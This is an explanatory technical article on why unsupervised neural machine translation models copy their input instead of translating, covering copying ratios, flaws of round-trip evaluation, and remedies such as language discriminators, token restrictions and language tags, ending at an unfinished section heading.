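Denoising is supposed to prevent a network from merely copying, but it still lets the network copy most of the words. If the noise drops one word in ten and shuffles the rest, the network has to restore the order and fill the gaps, but it can copy about nine tenths of the target's words from the input.

In *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that a model has to copy about 65% of tokens in denoising pre-training, but less than 10% in translation. They trained two English-to-German systems on 4.5 million real sentence pairs, one starting from random weights and the other from mBART, which was pre-trained by denoising. After 100 steps, the mBART system copied 89% of its words from the input, almost all of them wrongly, while the other system copied none.

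By the end of training, the share had fallen to 10.8% for the pre-trained system and risen to 9.3% for the other. In the human translations it was 8.5%, mostly names. The two systems also differed in some training settings, but these are unlikely to explain the initial 89-point gap. The experiment is good evidence that denoising teaches a model to copy, and that training on real translations can remove most of this tendency. Unsupervised training has no real translations, and a model that still copies would use its own copies as training inputs.

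*Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which introduced mBART, describes making the model generate only target-language tokens for the first 1,000 steps of back-translation, "to avoid it simply copying the source text".

Song and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They compared three ways of pre-training a network before unsupervised translation. Their own method, MASS, removes a stretch of the sentence from the input and has the decoder write only that stretch. From English to German, MASS led to 28.3 BLEU, compared with 24.9 for a method that trains the encoder and decoder separately and 20.9 for denoising. They suggest that denoising did worse because the decoder easily learns to copy the words that remain visible.

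Liu and colleagues cite this result as an empirical finding that denoising encourages copying, but the comparison measured translation quality, not the number of copied words. Song and colleagues also offer another explanation: a decoder that sees all the earlier words of a sentence can often guess the next one without using the encoder.

Removing denoising doesn't solve the problem either, since Lample and colleagues' system failed completely without it. Kim and colleagues keep denoising at the start and gradually lower its weight to zero, reasoning that it teaches word order early and may do harm later.

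The order of training may also matter. In the caption experiments where Liu and colleagues found almost complete copying, the decoder started with random weights and trained without back-translation for two passes through the data. Before it produced its first intermediate, it had been trained only to write in the language of its input.

### The first token and the language signal

Denoising has trained the decoder to continue English sentences in English, so if an intermediate sentence that should be French begins with "the", the decoder will probably continue it in English. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected that the first token largely determines the language of the rest.

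The researchers examined the numbers from which the decoder chooses its first token. In a model that copied, these numbers were similar for English-to-German and English-to-English tasks, so they reflected the input language rather than the requested one. They then added a language discriminator, a small classifier that penalises the model when these numbers indicate the wrong language. After this change, the numbers grouped by requested language, and copying on image captions fell sharply.

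This intervention shows that a stronger language signal during back-translation can prevent copying. It does not show that the first token influences the rest, because the penalty also changes weights that the model uses for every later token. Some outputs are evidence against a strong influence. With a weak penalty, one translation began "ein mann in an orange hat", switching to English after two German words. A Kazakh-to-English system without the penalty wrote "The" and then copied the rest of the sentence in Kazakh.

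Kim and colleagues tested the language signal more directly with two artificial languages. Every word was a single letter, lower case in one language and upper case in the other, and each language had 100 sentences. A small network could reach zero loss either by converting the case in both directions or by copying the letters.

The network learned to convert case in all ten runs when the uppercase and lowercase forms of each letter started with the same embedding, but in only two of ten when they started with separate embeddings. All twenty runs ended with zero reconstruction loss. The starting embeddings were the only planned difference, so the results are clear evidence that they can determine which of two perfect solutions training finds.

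According to Kim and colleagues, a network that starts with identical embeddings cannot distinguish the case of its input, so the decoder has to rely on the instruction to determine what to write. If the encoder reveals the input language, the decoder can stay in that language.

A shared vocabulary makes copying possible, but similar embeddings for corresponding words in the two languages can discourage it by making it harder for the model to tell which language the input is in.

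Kim and colleagues then applied the idea to real languages. Their system originally added a language embedding, a list of numbers identifying the language, to every input token. Removing it from the encoder raised Russian-to-English translation quality from 4.3 to 11.9 BLEU. They don't report how many fewer words the system copied, and some copying remained even in their best system.

### How much the starting model decides

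Although the starting embeddings had an effect in this small test, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020) found in *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?* that the starting point mattered surprisingly little in full-scale translation. They began iterative back-translation between German and English from six systems: one commercial translator built on hand-written rules, four systems trained on large or small sets of translated sentences, and one trained without any.

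Training ran for 60 rounds of one million sentences per direction. At first the starting system supplied all the translations, and over 30 rounds the new models' own translations gradually replaced them.

From German to English, the starting systems scored between 15.2 and 32.5 BLEU, and the final ones scored between 25.0 and 29.6. The standard deviation fell from 5.6 to 1.7. The final systems' translations were also more similar, averaging 49.3 BLEU when scored against each other, compared with 28.2 for the starting systems. Back-translation lowered the best starting system's score from 32.5 to 29.6.

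Kim and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They pre-trained one model on 20 million sentences and another on 10,000, then varied the amount of text used for translation training. The first model reached about 20 BLEU with 100,000 sentences, but the second never became a reasonable translation system, however much text it was given. They also saw more copying in their weaker systems and attributed it mainly to poor pre-training.

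The two results are compatible if back-translation improves any model that can already translate a little but cannot get a model that starts by copying to translate. Artetxe and colleagues did not test the second case, because all six of their starting systems could translate. They also trained a separate network for each direction, so copying could not spread between directions through shared weights.

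## What happens to the loss and to translation quality when a model copies?

When a translation model copies its input, the back-translation loss falls quickly, as it would if the model were learning to translate, but the translations score close to zero. Liu and colleagues observed this on Multi30K, a collection of image captions in English, German and French. They used one half of the captions for one language and the other half for the other, so the model never saw a caption together with its translation.

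In the English-French run, the back-translation loss dropped quickly while the share of copied words kept rising, until it levelled off at a high value. Ordinary training, with nothing added to prevent copying, ended with these results:

| Direction | BLEU | Copying ratio |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.22 | 87% |
| German to English | 0.19 | 84% |
| English to French | 0.14 | 89% |
| French to English | 0.10 | 83% |

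BLEU is this low because an English caption shares almost no word sequences with a German one.

There were enough captions to learn from. Lample and colleagues split the same collection in the same way and reached 22.74 BLEU from English to German and 32.76 from English to French. Their system started from a rough dictionary, and its separate word lists for each language kept it from copying whole sentences.

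### Computing the copying ratio

The copying ratio comes from the 2021 paper on pre-training by Liu and colleagues, a different research group. The formula is:

copying ratio = copied words in all outputs / total words in all outputs

A word counts as copied if the output repeats it from the input sentence. The 2021 paper counts whole words and leaves out punctuation.

In the caption about the man in the orange hat, eight of the output's nine English words are in the input. The ninth is "staring", where the input has the misspelling "starring". The ratio is 8/9, or 89%. In another caption, "a boston terrier" on "lush green grass" becomes "a boston dog" on "leafy grass", and everything else is unchanged. Twelve of that output's 14 words are copied, so the ratio is 86%. For the two sentences together, the formula adds the counts before dividing, which gives 20/23, or 87%.

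In both cases the model reworded the English slightly, so a check for outputs identical to their inputs would have missed them.

A good translation system has a copying ratio above zero, because translators keep most names and numbers. In the 2021 paper's English-German news test, human translators had a copying ratio of 8.5%. Names made up 5.7 percentage points of that, prepositions 1.1 ("in" is the same word in both languages), and numbers 0.8. The ratio can be much higher in a single sentence. The human translation "Der Militärführer Feldmarschall Hussein Tantawi war anwesend" correctly copies two of its seven words ("Hussein" and "Tantawi"), or 29%.

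The 2021 paper also computes a copying error rate, the share of copied words that do not occur in the reference translation. For the same sentence, the pre-trained system correctly copied the general's two names but also wrongly copied "Marshal", so its error rate was one in three. Over the whole test, the error rate was 27.6% for the pre-trained system and 17.4% for the one trained from scratch. Multiplying each error rate by the system's copying ratio shows that wrongly copied words made up about 3.0% of the pre-trained system's output and 1.6% of the other's.

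A few very bad translations can also have little effect on the average. Across the 3,003 test sentences, 9 human translations shared more than half their words with the source, compared with 20 translations from the system trained from scratch and 50 from the pre-trained system.

### Copying on news text

For their larger experiments, Liu and colleagues used news text from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They pre-trained both the encoder and the decoder on this text and then ran ordinary unsupervised training. The copying ratios below are averages over the two directions:

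| Language paired with English | Sentences in that language | Copying ratio | BLEU from English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 50 million | 11% | 14.10 | 16.92 |
| German | 50 million | 18% | 20.51 | 25.99 |
| French | 50 million | 23% | 22.87 | 25.88 |
| Chinese | 14 million | 29% | 6.36 | 4.28 |
| Kazakh | 4 million | 57% | 1.80 | 1.59 |
| Gujarati | 3 million | 68% | 2.12 | 0.54 |

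The Kazakh and Gujarati systems copied most of their output from the input and translated very little. One Kazakh sentence meaning "Actually, I have no objection" came back unchanged.

At the top of the table, the copying ratio is a poor indicator of translation quality. The French system copied twice as much as the Russian one and still translated much better. Part of the difference in copying is probably legitimate, since French keeps the spelling of most English names while Russian writes them in Cyrillic. The German ratio, though, is about twice the 8.5% that human translators produced on a similar test, so some of that copying was probably wrong. Kim and colleagues give an example from their own German-to-English system, which began a sentence with "Since the first Besichtigung", leaving the German word for "viewing" untranslated.

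### What language distance and data size explain

Liu and colleagues argue that a model can learn many correspondences between similar languages with plenty of text, and that it copies when it can't learn them. The table fits this, but it doesn't separate the effect of distance from English from the effect of having little text, because the two languages with the least text, Kazakh and Gujarati, are also distant from English. Chinese, with 14 million sentences, is Liu and colleagues' main evidence that distance matters even when text is plentiful.

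The German ratio was 87% on the small caption collection and 18% on news, but collection size may not explain the difference. The caption decoder also started from random weights, while the news decoder was pre-trained.

Two earlier studies varied these factors more carefully, but both measured translation quality rather than counting copied words. Kim and colleagues found that a German-English system trained on one million sentences per language scored within about 2 BLEU of one trained on 100 million. The Gujarati system had more than one million sentences, and a system that translates as well as the smaller German-English one cannot be copying most of its output, so a lack of text alone probably does not explain a copying ratio of 68%.

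Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, compared French and Russian on the same kind of text, United Nations documents. Their system first built a phrase-based translator from aligned word embeddings and then trained a neural network on its output. For each language pair, the training texts in the two languages came from different parts of the collection. Compared with ordinary training on translated sentences, the unsupervised system scored 2.9 BLEU lower for French to English and 5.7 lower for Russian to English. Russian is more distant from English than French is, but both unsupervised systems still scored above 20 BLEU.

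A mismatch in subject matter lowered the scores far more. When the French or Russian text came from the United Nations and the English text from general web pages, the scores fell to 3.9 for French and 0.7 for Russian. A second French run reached 17.4, and Marchisio and colleagues attribute this instability to random differences in the initial word embeddings. Sinhala and Nepali, which are distant from English and had poor, mismatched text, scored 0.2 and 0.4.

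Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in Chinese. Training on about 30 million Chinese sentences, most of them from news agencies between 1995 and 2008, gave 1.5 BLEU into English and 2.5 into Chinese. When they kept only the 1.7 million sentences collected from news websites between 2008 and 2018, and matched them with English text from similar years, the scores rose to 5.4 and 15.1. The 29% copying ratio for Chinese could therefore come partly from mismatched text.

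Distance between the languages, mismatched text and poor pre-training all make it harder for a model to learn which words correspond, and the worst cases seem to share this difficulty. Researchers could test this directly by cutting the German text to three million sentences, repeating the training of Liu and colleagues, and counting the copied words.

Large language models now handle several of these languages well, but they learn from huge multilingual collections, so their case differs from unsupervised translation. Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English passages through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian in turn, then back into English. With Gemini 3 Flash, 95% of the passages were still acceptable at the end. The figure was 95.5% for a chain through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, three of which are related to Gujarati.

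The amount of text available in a language still affects how well such models translate it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on round trips from English through 29 languages. Average quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. German makes up about 6% of the collection, while Kyrgyz, a close relative of Kazakh, makes up 0.013%. The quality gap for languages with little text is shrinking with each new generation of models.

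### Choosing a model by its round trip

A falling loss is usually good news, and a researcher who works without reference translations has no ordinary BLEU score to contradict it. The rule that Lample and colleagues used instead, picking the model with the highest round-trip BLEU, averages the score over both directions. With f for English to French, g for French to English, x for the English validation sentences and z for the French ones, the score is:

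S = ½ BLEU(x, g(f(x))) + ½ BLEU(z, f(g(z)))

Suppose one saved version of a model translates well but sometimes returns "start" where the original had "begin", so S is 60. A later version copies everything in both directions, so S is 100. The rule selects the later version. It also continues training as long as copying increases, because S keeps rising.

The rule cannot correct the loss because it has the same blind spot: both ignore the French sentence in between.

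The rule worked fairly well in the system it was designed for, but that system could not copy whole sentences. Lample and colleagues report that the models the rule selected were sometimes up to 1 or 2 BLEU worse than those chosen using 500 translated sentence pairs.

The rule may also have affected the caption experiments. Liu and colleagues stopped training when BLEU on the validation set had not improved for five passes, and they had split that set into separate halves without translations. This BLEU was therefore probably a round-trip score, which would have favoured the copying model.

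### The debate over round-trip evaluation

Long before anyone trained a model on round trips, people who could not read the target language used them to judge translation software. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) tested whether this works by running four texts of about 100 sentences through five free online systems and comparing the BLEU score of each forward translation with that of its round trip. The correlation over the 20 pairs was −0.04. With the F-score, a measure based on matching words, the correlation was 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

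A second experiment compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, with three hard ones. The forward scores showed a clear difference in difficulty, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

Somers explains that these systems fell back on word-for-word translation when they could not analyse a sentence. The translation was poor, but translating it back word for word recovered most of the original vocabulary. In one example, a sentence from the European Parliament became ungrammatical German and then ungrammatical English, yet the final version kept about two thirds of the original words and scored 59 BLEU. In another example, a system actually copied a word. It translated "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", leaving "tat" unchanged, and then translated that back into exactly "tit for tat".

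Zhuo and Skorobogat and colleagues are only partly right that the explanation is early statistical systems copying words. Somers mainly blames reversible word-for-word translation, which is closer to the cipher than to copying, and a 2010 reply describes the systems Somers tested as rule-based.

Van Zaanen and Zwarts, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, also rejected round trips as a measure of quality, even after combining several systems to limit the effect of any one system's errors. Aiken and Park (2010), replying to Somers in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, objected to his reliance on automatic scores, a doubt Somers had raised himself.

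Aiken and Park had a Korean speaker translate ten English passages into Korean. They then used Google Translate to turn that Korean into English, and called the result the one-way translation. For the round trip, Google Translate translated the original English into Korean and back. One English speaker rated how understandable each English result was, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.65.

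This is weak evidence that a round trip reveals the quality of its first half. Both English versions came from Google's Korean-to-English translation, and nobody rated the Korean that Google produced. A system that returned the English unchanged would have received top marks for the round trip.

Skorobogat and colleagues tested the older objections on current models with 60 difficult sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main test, and when told to translate faithfully, they reproduced awkward phrasing rather than fixing it in the back-translation. These results make it less likely that translating back hides errors, but both rankings come from round-trip scores. The close match with user ratings is stronger evidence because those ratings do not depend on a round trip.

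Both sides of the debate can be right. The score can rank models that already try to translate, but using it to train or select models also favours those that copy.

### Checks that expose copying

The most direct check compares the intermediate with the input. It needs no translations, and a researcher can plot the copying ratio next to the loss throughout training. The ratio needs a baseline, such as the 8.5% copying ratio in human translations of English news into German. The check is even simpler for English and Kazakh because they use different alphabets, so Kazakh letters in an English translation are easy to count.

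Language identification uses a classifier to determine which language a text is in. It also catches outputs that reword the input without translating it, like the caption with the "boston dog", even if they share few words with the input. Mixed sentences such as "ein mann in an orange hat" are harder to assign to one language. Classifiers can also be less reliable for languages with little text. Burkert and colleagues warn that automatic identification probably undercounts web pages in languages such as Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese.

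Neither check can tell whether a fluent German sentence means the same as the English one. For this, a small set of human translations is necessary. The table shows which failures each check would find in an English-to-German model:

| What the model writes | Round-trip BLEU | Comparison with the input | Language identification | Human translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The English input | misses it | finds it | finds it | find it |
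| The input reworded in English | mostly misses it | finds it if many words remain | finds it | find it |
| English in a letter cipher | misses it | misses it | finds it | find it |
| German from a shuffled dictionary | misses it | misses it | misses it | find it |

Researchers usually test published systems against human translations. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) points out that "unsupervised" describes only the training, and that the final evaluation always uses human translations. Copying is therefore most likely to go unnoticed in languages without a test set, which are also the ones that most need unsupervised translation.

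The other checks remain useful because a low score against human translations does not show what went wrong. The Gujarati-to-English system scored 0.54 BLEU, and only the copying ratio shows that much of the problem was untranslated text. A translation with a low copying ratio can still be wrong. For a Kazakh sentence about people who work in agriculture, the system of Liu and colleagues wrote "Their көпшілігі family life has changed". Only one of the six words is copied, but the sentence has nothing to do with agriculture.

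## What stops translation models from copying?

Translation models mostly stop copying when something forces the intermediate text to be in the right language. The round-trip loss doesn't check this, so researchers have added the requirement through an extra loss on the intermediate text, the model's design, its starting weights, or the way it selects words after training. Most of these remedies control only the language, so a model can still produce fluent German that means something else. Preventing that requires some information about which words in the two languages correspond.

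### A classifier that checks the intermediate

Liu and colleagues' language discriminator is a classifier that takes the decoder's first output vector (the numbers used to choose the first token) and predicts which language the model is about to write.

Training on a batch of English sentences starts with denoising. The model repairs damaged versions of the sentences, and the classifier learns to label the first output vectors as English. The classifier learns to recognise German from the German batches. During this step, the classifier's error updates only the classifier.

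The researchers then freeze the classifier, and the model translates clean English sentences into German. From the first output vector, the classifier gives a probability q that the model is writing German. The model translates its output back into English as usual, and training lowers the sum of two terms:

R(x) + λ · (−log q)

Here R(x) is the round-trip loss and λ is a weight the researchers choose. If the model is about to copy the English sentence and q is 0.02, the second term is 3.9 times λ. If q is 0.98, the term is 0.02 times λ. The translation back into English needs no classifier because the model learns from a real English sentence there.

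The added term directly trains a part of the model that the round-trip loss does not. The round-trip error signal stops at the words of the intermediate translation. The classifier uses the decoder's first output vector, which is computed before the decoder chooses a word, so the classifier's error can change the weights that produced the vector.

Liu and colleagues tried six weights on the image captions. The table gives BLEU, with the copying ratio in brackets:

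| Direction | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.22 (87%) | 15.78 (42%) | 25.91 (14%) | 27.96 (12%) | 24.35 (14%) | 20.66 (12%) |
| German to English | 0.19 (84%) | 22.04 (24%) | 28.46 (15%) | 30.05 (12%) | 25.60 (13%) | 26.74 (10%) |
| English to French | 0.14 (89%) | 24.73 (24%) | 39.72 (6%) | 42.74 (5%) | 41.26 (5%) | 30.65 (5%) |
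| French to English | 0.10 (83%) | 22.15 (25%) | 37.50 (7%) | 39.02 (6%) | 37.61 (6%) | 32.10 (7%) |

Even the smallest weight made a large difference, though many sentences still changed language partway through. With a weight of 0.01, the caption about the terrier began in German and ended with "in front of a white fence". With a weight of 1, the caption about the man in the orange hat was translated as "ein mann in einem orangefarbenen hut spielt bei etwas". This is correct except for the last three words, which mean that he is playing at something rather than staring.

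Too large a weight hurts the translation without reducing copying any further. From English to German, the copying ratio is 12% at weights of 1 and 100, but BLEU falls from 27.96 to 20.66. Liu and colleagues explain that the model then puts too much emphasis on telling the languages apart. At a weight of 100, lowering the classifier's loss by 0.01 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the round-trip loss by 1. The classifier doesn't check whether a German word is correct, so the model can reduce the total loss by making its first vector look slightly more German, even if the translation gets much worse.

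Two sample outputs show this kind of mistake. At a weight of 100, the man in the hat became "eine frau" (a woman), and the terrier became "eine boston terrier", with the feminine article instead of the masculine "ein". Both errors begin at the first word, where the penalty acts. These examples fit the explanation but are too few to establish the cause.

### What the classifier could not fix

On the larger news collections, Liu and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout. The arrows show the change when they added the classifier:

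| Language paired with English | Copying ratio | BLEU from English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18% → 19% | 20.51 → 20.40 | 25.99 → 25.85 |
| French | 23% → 25% | 22.87 → 21.22 | 25.88 → 26.92 |
| Russian | 11% → 11% | 14.10 → 13.49 | 16.92 → 16.12 |
| Chinese | 29% → 24% | 6.36 → 6.80 | 4.28 → 4.69 |
| Kazakh | 57% → 42% | 1.80 → 2.03 | 1.59 → 1.70 |
| Gujarati | 68% → 52% | 2.12 → 3.55 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

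Copying fell by about 15 percentage points for Kazakh and Gujarati, but BLEU stayed below 4. For German, French and Russian, which the model was already translating, five of the six scores fell slightly. The researchers suspect that similar languages need a smaller weight, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two problems. The model may not have learned which language to write in, and it may not have learned what the words mean. The caption experiments mainly faced the first problem, because the languages were similar and the encoder had already trained on both. The classifier solved it, and translation improved greatly. The Kazakh and Gujarati systems faced both problems, and the classifier gives no information about meaning.

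With the classifier, for example, the Kazakh system translated the sentence about people who work in agriculture as "Their family members have been in the area for the past two years." This output no longer contains the Kazakh word from the earlier one, but its meaning is no closer to that of the source sentence.

The chrF score, which compares short character sequences, improved more clearly than BLEU. For English to Gujarati, it rose from 7.95 to 11.71. This may partly reflect the change of alphabet, since any Gujarati text shares some letters with a Gujarati reference.

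The classifier therefore discourages copying but doesn't prevent the shuffled dictionary, because wrong German words are still German. It also checks only the start of the sentence, so the model can begin in German and continue in English. And because it has only two labels, it must label ciphertext as either English or German.

### Allowing only target-language tokens at first

mBART's restriction to target-language tokens, which lasts for the first 1,000 steps of back-translation, is more direct. According to *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation*, the researchers prevented the model from choosing any token that appears "less than 1%" in the target-language text. The footnote that describes this rule doesn't define the percentage. It is unlikely to mean a share of running text, because only a dozen or so English words are that common.

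When the model translates English into Nepali, the rule excludes ordinary English words, which Nepali text rarely contains. The early intermediates must then consist of Nepali tokens, and translating them back into English trains the model to change language. This may be why a temporary restriction can be enough. Once the intermediates are in the right language, the model's own training pairs train it to follow the instruction. Lifting the restriction afterwards also lets the model use rare words and copy names again.

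With this procedure, mBART scored 10.0 BLEU from Nepali to English and 8.2 from Sinhala to English. XLM, the system that Liu and colleagues built on, had scored 0.5 and 0.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction, because mBART also used a different pre-training method and was trained on 25 languages. Liu and colleagues report no run without the restriction.

The rule should work best for languages with different alphabets. English and German share many word pieces, so a model could still spell out some English words from pieces that are common in German. Like the classifier, the rule doesn't prevent a shuffled dictionary.

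### Language tags

A language tag is a marker that tells the model which language to write. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, found that the tag's position can matter a great deal. They trained models on real sentence pairs that always had English on one side, then tested translation between the other languages, such as Italian to Dutch, for which the models had seen no pairs.

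| Where the tags go | Wrong language, small collection | BLEU | Wrong language, large collection | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target language, before the input | 9.2% | 16.0 | 1.2% | 32.3 |
| Target language, before the output | 29.5% | 10.4 | 1.1% | 30.7 |
| Source and target language, before the input | 94.1% | 2.0 | 79.5% | 8.0 |
| Source language before the input, target language before the output | 48.9% | 7.7 | 2.3% | 29.8 |

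The small collection had about 145,000 sentence pairs per direction, and the large one, speeches from the European Parliament, had 1.96 million. On language pairs that included English, all four arrangements scored almost the same, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

Adding a tag for the source language did the most damage. This is probably because every Italian sentence in training had an English translation, so a model could use the Italian tag to predict that the output should be English. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect in unsupervised translation, where removing the language signal from the encoder improved the Russian system.

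A target-language tag helps only if the model learns to use it during training. Wu and colleagues trained their models on real translations, where the tag determined which of several possible languages to output. Round trips with copied intermediates don't teach the model to use the tag, because it can reconstruct the input perfectly without it. Unsupervised systems usually add a language embedding to every token instead. Liu and colleagues note that this embedding serves a similar purpose to a tag and has not prevented copying in distant or low-resource languages.

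### Separate decoders and vocabularies

In the 2018 system of Artetxe and colleagues, each language has its own decoder with its own vocabulary. To translate from French into English, the system encodes the sentence with a shared encoder and generates the translation with the English decoder. That decoder is trained only to produce English, so the system can't copy whole French sentences, but it can still produce the wrong English words.

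*On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* measured what separate word lists cost in a model for 11 languages:

| Vocabulary | Parameters | Wrong language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all languages | 308 million | 29% | 10.2 |
| Separate in the decoder | 515 million | 5% | 12.4 |
| Separate in the encoder and the decoder | 722 million | 84% | 2.1 |

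The model grows because each language needs its own vector for a token that the languages used to share. Separating the encoder's vocabulary as well made the result far worse. The paper suggests that the model then links the input language directly to an output language and ignores the tag.

A method that needs less compute splits only the tokens that are frequent in more than one language. The word "love" in English text might become an English-only token, while a rarer piece stays shared. This reduced wrong-language output to 8% without extra training compute. But only 15% of the original model's wrong-language outputs were copies of the input, and 77% were in English. The experiment is therefore better evidence about control of the output language than about copying.

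Using separate vocabularies in unsupervised translation also means losing the large gain that Lample and colleagues' follow-up system got from shared word pieces. Kim and colleagues warn that such remedies may weaken regularisation (the pressure on a network to find general solutions), which unsupervised training depends on because its signal is so weak.

Older phrase-based systems had a similar safeguard. Kim and colleagues point out that such a system can use only the translation rules in its table, and that a language model trained on the output language scores the result. A German language model would give a low score to a sentence left in English.

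### Noise and the starting model

Noise prevents a network from learning to repeat its input word for word, but doesn't tell it to change language. In their first system, Lample and colleagues damaged the intermediate as well as the input for denoising. With C as the noise procedure, the round-trip loss becomes −log P(x | C(f(x))). If the forward model f copies its input, this is

−log P(x | C(x)) = D(x)

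which is exactly the denoising loss. A copying model would then spend all of its training repairing damaged sentences in their own language. Its loss would no longer be zero, because it could not always guess the missing words. But the noise damages a translated intermediate just as much, so copying could still have the lower loss. In this system, the separate word lists were what kept whole sentences from coming through unchanged.

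Better alignment between the languages discourages both copying and shuffled dictionaries. If the encoder produces the same code for "a dog" and "ein Hund", the input language can't be identified from the code, as in the experiment with upper- and lower-case letters, and the code also carries some information about meaning.

Lample and colleagues also encouraged such codes with a discriminator, but used it in the opposite way to the one described above. The discriminator learns to identify the input language from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to produce output that makes it guess wrong. Removing the discriminator lowered BLEU on the captions by 3.4 to 5.3 points, depending on the translation direction. They acknowledge that even perfectly matched codes don't guarantee that individual sentences correspond. For example, an encoder could mix the two languages completely and still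 place "dog" next to "Katze" (German for "cat").

The starting model matters for programming languages too. *Summarize and Generate to Back-translate* (2022) reports that PLBART, a model pre-trained on code, could not produce even poor code in a programming language other than that of its input, so back-translation had nothing to improve. The paper has a model summarise the code in English and then generate code in the other language from the summary, so that the output no longer comes directly from the input code.

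Translated sentences are the most reliable remedy where any exist, because they show the model which language to write and what the words mean. Kim and colleagues found that 50,000 German-English sentence pairs, combined with ordinary back-translation, beat unsupervised training on 100 million sentences per language. For Russian, 20,000 pairs were enough. When they used all the available pairs, the Gujarati-to-English score rose from 0.6 to 14.2 and the Kazakh-to-English score from 2.0 to 12.5. They advise against building unsupervised translation products when even a small set of pairs exists.

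### Penalising copied words after training

Another way to discourage copying is to change how the trained model chooses its words. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the copying ratio in their 2021 paper on pre-training, propose multiplying the score of every token that occurs in the input by a constant α, except for punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. A value of 0.7 worked best on English to German.

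Suppose the model gives "Marshal" a probability of 0.5 and "Feldmarschall" 0.4. The penalty lowers "Marshal" to 0.35, so the model writes "Feldmarschall". If the model gives the name "Hussein" 0.95, the penalty lowers it to 0.67, and the model still copies the name. When the model chooses one word at a time, the penalty prevents it from copying a word only if that word was less than 1.43 times as likely as the best alternative.

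In the pre-trained system, the penalty had these effects on 3,003 test sentences:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Copying ratio | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Share of copied words that were wrong | 27.6% | 16.8% |
| Translations that shared over half their words with the input | 50 | 20 |
| BLEU | 29.4 | 29.6 |

The extra work slowed the system by less than 1%, but the best constant depends on the text. On information technology texts, where many terms should stay unchanged, encouraging copying with a value of 1.2 raised BLEU from 29.8 to 31.5.

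This system had learned from real sentence pairs and needed only a small correction. The penalty would do little to stop a model that has learned to copy everything. If such a model gives "hat" a probability of 0.99 and "Hut" 0.005, the penalised score of "hat" is still 0.69. A much stronger penalty would force the model to write something else, but it has never learned which German word to choose.

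### Wrong-language output in large language models

Large language models rarely need these remedies for ordinary translation, because a clear instruction is usually enough. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, tested 12 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences per pair. They tried three prompts. One gave only the names of the languages, another asked for a translation, and the strictest added that the model should "only output the target text". An automatic classifier then identified the language of each output. The table shows the share in the wrong language for six of the models:

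| Model | Language names only | Asked to translate | Asked for the target text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 31.8% | 0.5% |
| T5Gemma XL | 25.4% | 19.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.7% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.2% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 11.7% | not tested | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

With the strictest prompt, eight of the twelve models were below 1%. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) likewise found that this prompt gave the cleanest translations and that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp followed it best.

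The high rates for the looser prompts probably exaggerate the problem. Nearly all of Gemma's wrong-language outputs also contained explanations, so many may be correct translations followed by long commentary in English. The samples that Qian and Scherrer inspected were mostly in English or the source language, so some copying or rewording of the input remains.

Researchers now usually call the wider problem language confusion. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines it as answering in a language other than the one the user asked for, or switching languages mid-reply, and says it is not frequent in all languages. *OLA* (2026) looks at a harder case, in which the user mixes two languages without saying which to answer in. A tag or a stricter prompt can't settle the choice unless someone first decides which language the user wants.

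A recent remedy, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), blocks tokens from unwanted language families as the model writes, much like mBART's early restriction. The paper examines points where Qwen3-8B might switch language because a token from another language is among the candidates for the next word. At these points, the wrong-language token was the model's first choice 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among its top three 99.29% of the time. Blocking works because these models usually have a suitable word available, which the Kazakh system often did not.

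ReCoVeR adds a vector for the desired language to the model's activations while it writes. In tests on 18 languages, this reduced language confusion and largely preserved performance on other tasks. Another approach is to train the model further on pairs of answers, one in the right language and one that mixes languages. *TLPO* (2026) cautions that rejecting a whole answer for a few wrong-language words can also teach the model to avoid the correct information it contains, and proposes training on individual tokens.

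Models still struggle when they have to learn the vocabulary from the prompt. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests them on translation between languages defined by a formal grammar. They sometimes leave source words untranslated and sometimes choose target-language words that are wrong for the sentence. Blocking source-language words in the output would prevent this copying, but the model would still have to find the right translations.

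These results all concern models that learned to translate by means other than round trips. If a developer trains a large language model on round trips without checking the intermediate text, copying has the same advantage as before, and the model may lose its ability to follow an instruction to write German.

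## Can a model still pass its input through when the intermediate has to look right?

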